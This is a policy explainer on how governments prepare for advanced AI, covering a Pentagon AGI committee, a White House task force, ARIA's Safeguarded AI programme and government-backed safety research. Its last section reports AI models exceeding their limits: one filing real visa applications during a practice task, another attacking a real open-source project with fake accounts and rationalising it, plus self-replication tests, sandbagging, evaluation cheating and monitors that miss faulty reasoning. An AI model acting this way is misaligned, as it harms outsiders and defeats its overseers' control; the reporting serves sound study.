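The fifth duty comes closest to addressing loss of control, because it requires the strategy to consider whether people could override an AI system. An override would be of little use if, for example, a system rerouted supply convoys faster than staff officers could follow and none of them could tell that the routes had gone wrong. The committee would therefore also have to think about monitoring and training.

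No public record shows that the Pentagon formed the committee on time. In *The NDAA*, a legal analysis of the defence act, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign of the committee or of a first meeting as of 30 June 2026. The law doesn't oblige the Pentagon to announce either, so the committee may have been meeting in private. The public report due on 31 January 2027 will be the first firm test.

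Even if the committee exists, it could achieve little. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own, and if it meets quarterly, it would have met only three or four times before its report was due. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will delegate the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the harder disagreements. The committee has nothing more to deliver after the report, and it expires on 31 December 2027. Its members also work for Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who wrote in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

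### What members of Congress wanted from it

The committee began as *S. 2604* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota. The bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with nearly the same members and the same three deadlines. It defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Rounds was mainly interested in how the military could acquire AGI, and his bill suggested purchase commitments, loans and partnerships with companies.

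The final law dropped the financing ideas and Rounds's definition of AGI, and added risk mitigation, human override and the quarterly meetings. The compromise that House and Senate negotiators published in December 2025 had no definition, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's, which requires a system to match people at any task. An officer using Rounds's definition might report the arrival of AGI years before an officer using IBM's would.

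Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth on 3 March 2026 with questions for the committee and asked for a briefing within 60 days. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) prints the letter, which has six groups of questions:

- How far behind is China, and could the Pentagon predict what its next models will do?
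- What do China's scientists and officials believe about AGI and superintelligence?
- Could AI that improves AI give one country a lasting lead?
- How do Chinese developers' security practices compare with American ones?
- How might China sabotage American AI development?
- Could the United States detect advanced AI in a secret data centre?

These questions are more specific than anything in the law, and analysts could later check the answers to several of them. But all six are about rivalry with China. Banks did not ask what the Pentagon would do if an American system escaped its developer's control.

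Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed something much larger in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have added an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to the next defence act, under the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The officer would have had to:

- define tiers of AGI for use in intelligence and procurement;
- run war games on AI crises, then write response plans that name the companies and officials to call;
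- find gaps in the department's legal powers;
- consider guarding the most dangerous systems with methods that the Department of Energy uses for nuclear secrets;
- assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure central project.

Harrigan also tried to fix the staffing problem. At least half of the technical staff would have needed graduate-level education or equivalent experience, and they would have spent at least 90 days at a time working in leading AI laboratories. Every general and admiral would have taken a course covering alignment and control.

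It is unclear what happened to the amendment after Harrigan filed it with the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may vote on. No record of a vote has surfaced. The amendment is the most practical of the three proposals because it would make officials rehearse a crisis and write down who does what, while Rounds and Banks asked for analysis.

### The Super Intelligence Force

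Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, a few days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that Hegseth and Vice-President JD Vance are members, and that former officials such as Condoleezza Rice take part from outside.

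The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. From that date it has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to report to Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of too much regulation. According to Hindustan Times, the charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get past safeguards.

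At the same meeting, the Force commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists its three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and dual-use applications, meaning those with both civilian and harmful uses;
- model control and accountability.

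The third could be about loss of control in the sense that worries AGI researchers, or equally about which company is liable when a chatbot causes damage. The published description doesn't specify which.

So far, incidents have driven the Force's work more than forecasts have. Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the Force's first action. The Force told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm, and it put Michael in charge of designing a way to report them.

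The Force had issued no binding rules by early December. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it did not discuss any at its first meeting. On 3 December it met six companies that had signed the White House Accord and agreed dates with them. By the end of the year, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to CNA (2026), so they bear directly on loss of control. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that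 the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Other departments have begun to organise around the Force. The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November to coordinate investigations and lawsuits and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as enforcement and the protection of American technology, which has more to do with people who misuse AI than with AI that nobody can control.

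Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the Force has no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A president can dissolve it as easily as he created it. The Pentagon committee is safer from dissolution until its expiry date, but the same people do much of the work on both. Michael's post makes him a member of the committee by law, and he is also a vice-chair of the Force and now oversees the Pentagon's chief AI office. That office was renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026, with no change of mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

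### Scenarios and risk registers

Planners can deal with uncertainty about AI by describing several possible futures and asking how a policy would fare in each. Britain's Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, did this for the 2023 Bletchley summit. It considered five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. It combined these into five scenarios for 2030, including one in which anyone can use powerful, unpredictable open models and one in which AI disappoints its investors.

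Testing a policy against different scenarios shows where it would fail. AISI's testing agreements with developers work if a handful of companies own every dangerous model. If anyone can download one, there is nobody to make the agreement with, and the government has to plan its defences on the assumption that criminals already have it. If AI advances less than expected, the agreements do little harm, but an expensive emergency programme would look wasteful.

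The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took a simpler approach in its 2026 paper on AI trajectories to 2030. It described futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considered all four plausible. Such scenarios are useful to a minister whose advisers all assume the same future. But they normally come without probabilities, so the minister can't use them to work out how to divide a budget between the four futures. They also omit possibilities the writers didn't think of.

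A risk register scores risks numerically. Britain's National Risk Register rates the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst case for each danger, such as a flood or a cyberattack on the power grid. Each risk has a lead department, so it is clear who should act when something goes wrong. The likelihood scores cover the next two years for malicious acts and the next five for accidents and natural hazards.

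AI fits this system badly. The 2023 register listed it among "chronic" risks, the slow-moving problems that officials handle separately from sudden emergencies. The steady spread of disinformation fits that category, but an AI system escaping from a laboratory would be an emergency. Officials also score risks over a five-year window, so anything they expect in ten years gets a low score, even if preparing for it would take eight.

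### Assessments of catastrophic risk

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security to assess threats that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction. The department asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, to help. RAND's 2024 report covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

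Comparing risks this way can show which ones are changing. The chance of a large asteroid impact is about the same as it was a century ago, while RAND judged that the risk from AI could be growing. RAND also found that AI could make other catastrophes more likely, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen. Officials responsible for pandemics therefore have a reason to follow AI even if AGI never arrives.

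Probabilities are harder to compare. Geologists can estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt from the traces of past eruptions, but no AI system has ever caused a global catastrophe, so any figure for AI rests on argument and judgement. Listing it beside the volcano figure would make it look more reliable than it is. The law also requires a new assessment only every ten years, which suits volcanoes much better than AI.

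### Expert forecasts

Some governments ask people to forecast events as probabilities and then score their accuracy. In 2020, Britain's Cabinet Office launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal tournament in which officials from many departments forecast world events. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. After a few hundred questions, the organisers can tell which forecasters are reliable.

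Scoring forecasters against outcomes works for questions that resolve within months. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2045 can't be confirmed until then, so a good record on elections or wars is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting AGI. Forecasters can still build a record on nearer questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain test by next summer.

Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who as a group gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later, though the two milestones are nearly the same. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey the year before. Planners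 can reasonably conclude that experts are very uncertain, but they shouldn't base a timetable on 2047.

### Indicators that trigger action

An indicator avoids some of these problems, because officials decide in advance what they will do when it reaches a certain level and don't have to agree on when that will happen. The European Union's AI Act contains one. If a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks.

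Officials measure the number of operations used to train a model because they can count them, but that number is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer who finds a more efficient method can build a dangerous model below the threshold. A trigger for government action also has to be met early enough for the action to work.

False alarms are another difficulty, particularly in answering Banks's question about secret data centres. He suggested watching power use, cooling, chip shipments and building layouts. Suppose a country has 1,000 large data centres and five are secretly training advanced AI. If a monitoring system detects 90% of the secret ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will raise about 54 alarms, of which only four or five are real. That is far fewer sites to investigate than 1,000, but analysts would still need a second source, such as an informant or intercepted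 messages, before anyone acted.

### Planning for 2027 and for 2047

Two published forecasts show how a planner might use these methods together. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Grace's survey, mentioned above, gives an even chance that AI will be able to do every job more cheaply than people by 2047. Superintelligence goes well beyond that milestone, but either would transform a government's work.

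Imagine an official who has to choose preparations in January 2027. The lead times below are rough guesses.

| Preparation | Ready | If the date is late 2027 | If the date is 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports from AI companies | within months | worthwhile | worthwhile |
| Better security for AI models and government networks | partly within months | worthwhile | worthwhile |
| A crisis exercise with the companies | within months | worthwhile | worthwhile if repeated |
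| A 50-person crisis team on call at all hours | within months | worthwhile | mostly idle for two decades |
| Doctoral training in alignment | from 2032 | too late | worthwhile |
| A new, highly secure public computing centre | around 2030 | too late | worthwhile |

The top three measures make sense on either date, mainly because they also help with existing AI. An incident system would have been useful when Anthropic's model filed the visa applications. Better security keeps out human thieves as well as rogue AI. An exercise costs little and will probably reveal planning gaps, such as two departments that each expect the other to call the company.

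The others depend on the date. A long wait would make the crisis team expensive. If each member costs $250,000 a year, the team costs $12.5 million a year, or $250 million over 20 years. Doctoral training would be too slow for the early date, because its first graduates would arrive five years after it.

It would be a mistake to fund only the work that suits the more believable forecast, because both forecasts allow for a wide range of dates. The researchers in Grace's survey gave a 10% chance that their milestone would arrive by 2027. *AI 2027* described its scenario as close to the single most likely path, but its median dates were somewhat later.

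Suppose the official trusts the survey and puts the chance of a transformation in 2027 at 5%, since some of the years behind that 10% have already passed. If a crisis team would prevent $500 million of expected damage in a transformation, its expected value is 5% of that, or $25 million, which is twice its cost for the year. The team would be worth funding at any probability above 2.5%. The official can pay for one year and decide again next January, when there will be more evidence. The same reasoning applies to doctoral training for someone who believes in the early date, since they could be wrong and the training takes years to start.

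The Pentagon committee's timetable looks odd under both forecasts. The committee expires in the same month that superintelligence arrives in the early forecast. If the late forecast is right, that is two decades too soon, and another office would have to keep the committee's plans up to date.

### A commission, a select committee or neither

A planning body can be left understaffed and with unfinished work after attention moves on. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an audit of the Pentagon's work on the responsible use of AI. Three of the ten authorised posts in the office in charge of that work were filled as of February, according to Military Times (2026). Of the 64 tasks in the department's own plan, 29 remained unfinished in April.

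The working council that coordinates this effort didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter setting how often it must meet, and the auditors warned that it could lapse again. The Pentagon accepted their recommendations to write a charter and address staffing.

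Congress requires the AGI committee to meet every quarter, which protects it against one of these failures. Congress did not address the other, and the committee has no staff of its own. Harrigan's initiative would have had a similar weakness despite its hiring rules, because he wanted to put it under the same chief AI office that had left seven of the ten posts empty. Officials there told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

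A congressional commission would have its own members and staff. In 2023 Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Anna Eshoo proposed a national AI commission of 20 experts, half chosen by each party, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. The model was the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in August 2018. It had a full-time staff and published its reasoning, and Congress later turned many of its recommendations into law. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and several other members came from companies that stood to gain from government spending on AI. A new commission on AGI would need members who understand frontier models but don't own shares in the companies that build them.

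Speed is the larger problem. The earlier commission delivered its final report in March 2021, more than two and a half years after the law that created it. If Congress approved a new commission in early 2027 and it worked at the same pace, it would report in the second half of 2029, which is early enough for a milestone in 2047 but too late for one in 2027.

A select committee of the House could start much sooner, because the House can create one without the approval of the Senate or the president. Its members could question the Pentagon in closed session and, if the House gave them the power, summon company executives. The House created a similar committee, on competition with China, in January 2023. Such a committee ends with each Congress unless the House renews it, and its members have to campaign for reelection, so it is poorly suited to research that takes a decade.

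The two would do different jobs, and a select committee is the better one to start with. Most urgently, someone needs to ask whether the Pentagon committee has met, who is doing its work and what will happen to its plans after 2027. Basumallik and colleagues think that even one or two persistent members of Congress could improve the Pentagon committee's chances through letters, hearings and requests for briefings. This would cost almost nothing and could start before the January report.

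## Can a multi-year research programme keep up with AI?

A research programme can take years to report, and AI may change a great deal in that time. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, ran into this problem with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in mid-2024 and runs to the end of 2027. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award, nearly a third of the budget, before choosing who would get it, because AI companies seemed likely to develop much of the same technology. It moved the money to tools that should become more useful as AI improves.

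### The original idea

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted stronger evidence of safety than tests can give. A test covers a finite list of questions, and a model that passes may still fail on one that is not on the list. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after a mathematical proof has shown that its chance of causing harm stays below a set limit. The proof would have to cover every situation the designers consider plausible.

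*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the three components. A simplified controller for Britain's power grid shows how they fit together. It charges and discharges batteries to keep the grid's frequency close to 50 hertz.

1. The **world model** describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. In this example, the controller halves any deviation from 50 hertz each second, and then changes in supply and demand shift the frequency by at most 0.2 hertz.
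2. The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable. Here, the frequency must never be more than 0.5 hertz away from 50.
3. The **verifier** checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model. If the deviation is at most 0.4 hertz, halving it leaves at most 0.2, and the next disturbance can only bring it back up to 0.4. A grid that starts within 0.4 hertz therefore stays there.

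A short program can check this argument, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. The proof covers every possible sequence of disturbances, whereas a simulation covers only the ones somebody tried. But the proof assumes that no single disturbance shifts the frequency by more than 0.2 hertz. If two large power stations failed one after the other, and each failure shifted it by 0.3 hertz, the deviation could go from 0.4 to 0.5 and then to 0.55, which would put the grid outside its limits even though the proof was still valid.

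Real grids also suffer random faults, so a realistic specification would limit the probability of harm. One of Dalrymple's examples requires a chance below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms anyone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Without that comparison, a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway would count against the AI. Dalrymple also suggested a simple backup controller that would take over whenever the verifier could not approve the main controller's next action in time.

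### The three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the work into three areas, each meant to answer a common doubt about the idea:

- **Scaffolding** was for people who doubt that anyone can define real-world safety mathematically. Researchers would create a language for world models, specifications and proofs, along with software to store and check them. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million for the software and its user interfaces, on top of its grants for theory.
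- **Machine learning** addressed the doubt that AI with such proofs could compete with ordinary AI. One organisation would get £18 million to adapt frontier models so that they could write world models, find proofs and train controllers that pass the checks.
- **Applications** had to show that industry would use the result. ARIA planned to spend £5.4 million on a first phase with about ten teams and £8.4 million on a second.

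One of the application teams, Thomas Morstyn's group at Oxford, is studying how AI could coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid. Its method trains many controllers to make local decisions that work well together. Grid operators have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

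Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration by the programme would persuade companies and governments worldwide to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In a revised version of his thesis, he expected ARIA's research to open up new ways of making AI safe within 3 to 10 years.

### The cancelled award

ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning award on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. Applying took a lot of work. Proposals could run to 50 pages, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) required the winner to be a British nonprofit with world-class cybersecurity and at least £3.6 million promised by other funders.

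Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should. ARIA explained the decision on 28 November in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. A dedicated team would have spent two years developing abilities that he now expected ordinary models to have soon.

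Some evidence supported this forecast at the time. In a benchmark published in September 2025, off-the-shelf language models had to write programs and prove that the programs met a specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, but on only 27% in Lean, a more demanding one. Models have improved greatly since then. But the cancelled team would also have trained controllers for physical systems, and success with software is weaker evidence that companies will train those unprompted.

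### A new director and a second thesis

In 2026, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, took over as director. That year ARIA also dropped the £8.4 million second phase of applications but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency had designed that phase assuming that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, an assumption that turned out to be wrong.

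In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out a new plan with two areas, tooling and applications. Ammann thought a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Dalrymple had expressed a similar view in January. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he said that the science needed to make AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to limit the damage.

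The first applications are in cybersecurity. AI is making attacks easier, and researchers can find out within weeks whether a piece of software withstands one, while a new grid controller might need years of trials. Microelectronics, which comes later, matters because a program with no errors can still be vulnerable if the chip it runs on leaks information.

Proving software correct used to take too much work for most purposes. The proof for seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI can now do much of the search for a proof, and a small checking program rejects any that are wrong. Software that had been proved correct has already protected a manned helicopter from determined attackers, in a DARPA programme called HACMS. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

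ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals published on 20 May, offered £20 million for three to six teams to build secure software in eight-week cycles. Each team would spend six weeks building a component and proving that it meets its specification, then a separate team would attack it for a week. In the final week, the builders would study the results and choose a harder target. The attackers are necessary because a proof only rules out errors covered by the specification, which may omit a real line of attack.

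### Results so far

ARIA has published more plans than results. In August 2026 it listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* does not give reasons for the closures, and some of the closed projects may have finished. The theorists were due to deliver a full definition of the programme's mathematical languages in September 2026, but ARIA has not announced that they did.

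Some of the theory is relevant to the grid. In April 2026 two of the funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions, which are mathematical quantities that can prove a system will settle into a stable state. If engineers could prove that each part of a grid is stable and then combine the proofs, they would not have to analyse millions of devices at once.

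A team working on the supply of medicines has produced the most concrete output so far. It interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified where AI with safety guarantees would be most useful. It is now working with companies to build and test such systems.

The first cybersecurity teams were due to start on 1 September 2026. On 3 December, ARIA was still promising in *Safeguarded AI* to name them "in the coming months". ARIA has therefore not yet shown publicly that the new approach can produce secure software, or that the original one can make an AI controller safe enough for a real grid.

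### How far AI moves during a grant

METR measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length means how long a human expert would take. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In a January 2026 update, it estimated a doubling time of roughly four months since 2023. The table applies both rates to ARIA's planned timetables as an illustration, not a forecast, since either rate could change.

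| Period | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning award, from call to choice of winner | 5 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Machine-learning award, from call to end of work | 30 | 4.3 | 7.5 |
| Software grant, from start to decision on whether to continue | 12 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| One cybersecurity cycle | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If a model could do one-hour tasks when ARIA issued the machine-learning call, its successors at the end of the work could do 20-hour tasks at the slower rate. At the faster rate, they could do 180-hour tasks, which is more than a month of full-time work. Applicants would have had to plan for both. The cybersecurity call allowed about five months from publication to the attackers' first report. In the same time, ARIA would only have chosen a winner for the machine-learning call.

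For some research, the problem is smaller than these numbers imply. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that succeeds half the time is far too unreliable to run a power grid. More importantly, a doubling does not make every project obsolete, and some benefit from it.

### What to fund when AI is changing quickly

A much better model released halfway through would affect the cancelled award and the toolkit very differently. A team adapting models to find proofs would have little left to do if the new one found them unaided. A proof checker would become more valuable, because there would be more proofs to check. Tools that help people inspect specifications and assumptions would also become more valuable, because those can still contain mistakes once AI does the proving.

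Companies may also use the toolkit to train their models, because cheating is much harder when a model must prove that its program works in every case than when it only has to pass tests. But this training could make frontier models more capable in general, so public money would help speed up the progress that ARIA is struggling to keep up with.

Funders can't always tell beforehand whether companies' AI models will make a project redundant, but paying in stages reduces the loss if they do. If an £18 million project would bring £40 million of public benefit, but has a 60% chance of becoming redundant within a year because of those models, its expected benefit is £16 million. Paying for it all at the start therefore loses £2 million on average. If the funder instead pays £4 million for the first year and the other £14 million only if the work is still needed, the expected cost drops to £9.6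 million, which is £6.4 million less than the expected benefit.

The calculation assumes that researchers work equally well on short contracts. If the best ones went elsewhere and the benefit fell by 40%, the gain would disappear. That risk is one argument for stable long-term funding, especially for theory, where a doctoral student may need years to learn the mathematics before contributing.

Stable funding also matters because the parts of a programme depend on one another. Under ARIA's original timetable, the organisation that won the machine-learning award would have taken over maintenance of the toolkit's code in 2027. When ARIA cancelled the award, the toolkit lost its future maintainer, and Ammann's thesis lists long-term maintenance among the unsolved problems.

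ARIA's new plan depends on decades of work on proof checkers and databases. The seL4 proof dates from 2009, long before language models could help with such proofs. A funder that supported only projects likely to pay off within a few months would probably have turned down the seL4 project.

ARIA left the contracts, funding and objectives of its existing tooling teams unchanged. The software grants last 27 to 30 months, and ARIA decides after 12 months whether to continue them. For cybersecurity, though, it now considers proposals every quarter. Applicants in the cycle that opened on 4 September 2026 were to get an answer by 30 November, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. This division makes sense because the theory is less likely to go out of date than a choice of which software to secure.

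The power to cancel still has a drawback, mainly for applicants. ARIA reserves the right to make no awards in a cycle or to close the call early, so a team can spend weeks on a proposal that nobody judges. For the machine-learning award, ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing their bids. Paying for proposals adds little to the cost of a large programme and makes good teams more willing to apply to a funder that may cancel.

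## What has government-backed research found?

Publicly funded researchers have measured rapid growth in abilities that an AI system would need to escape human control, such as breaking into computers and copying itself. In 2026 they also studied a model that attacked a real software project without permission. How far these findings apply to superintelligence is much less certain, since nobody can test a system that does not exist yet.

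### The international assessment

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit commissioned, summarises published research and does not recommend policies. Its advisory panel had one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. The United States withheld its support from this edition.

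A system could escape human control if it learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Bengio and colleagues found early signs of these abilities in current systems, but not at a level that would let a system escape. The system would also have to use these abilities against its overseers, and they would have to give it the opportunity.

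The experts disagreed widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the damage could be so great. Much of the disagreement is about what systems that nobody has built yet will be able to do, how they will behave and how much people will entrust to them, so more tests of today's models won't settle all of it. The report also came out in February 2026, five months before the most serious incidents of that year.

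### What AISI measures

The latest edition of UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. Several of these tests measure abilities a system would need to escape its overseers.

In a typical cybersecurity test, the model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need. By late 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, compared with less than 10% two years earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. That year a model also completed an expert task for the first time, one that a person might need ten years' experience to do. The length of the cyber tasks that models could do unaided was doubling every eight months. Recent models have exceeded that trend, according to a post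 in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, which puts the doubling time at "every few months".

AISI tests self-replication by breaking it into parts. A model has to obtain money and computing power, copy its own weights off a secured server, install them elsewhere and keep the copy running. Success on these tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the tasks were simplified, and AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. A model that passed each of four stages 60% of the time would pass all four about 13% of the time. With ten independent, undetected attempts, it would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

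AISI also checked whether models could deliberately do badly on a test. Some could when told to, but it had no evidence that models did so spontaneously or tried to copy themselves, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

These scores can be too low or too high. AISI later found that models perform better when testers allow them more computing power, so a test with a low limit understates what a determined user could achieve with a model. In July 2026 it reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations, which may make a model seem more capable than it is.

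### The model that attacked a real project

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs, ten of which included actions outside the limits of the exercise. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

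In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer, who approves changes, to accept it. The attack failed. In its reasoning, the model had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

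*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at AISI replayed the incident to test whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. If it had, better information should have stopped it. On long tasks, software periodically summarises a model's work so far, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it about the target.

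About four added facts were enough to make the model answer, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But even with 16 added facts, it continued the attack in every run.

A direct prohibition reduced attacks far more than evidence that the model should stop. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Developers would normally put such a rule in the original instructions, where it might work better or worse than in a summary.

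Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it continue its task. For example, Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses AI tools would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

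The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they could attack an outsider to complete a cybersecurity challenge. The table shows how often each tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave in the runs where it didn't.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver the attack | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
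| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because a model held back by practical obstacles may attack once it is skilled enough to overcome them. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing tests better. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, on the other hand, may overstate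 what it would do on the real internet, because it stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

Mythos 5 also stood out in Anthropic's own replays. From one point in the original run, it started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026). Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues are less confident about monitoring in general. In a separate incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

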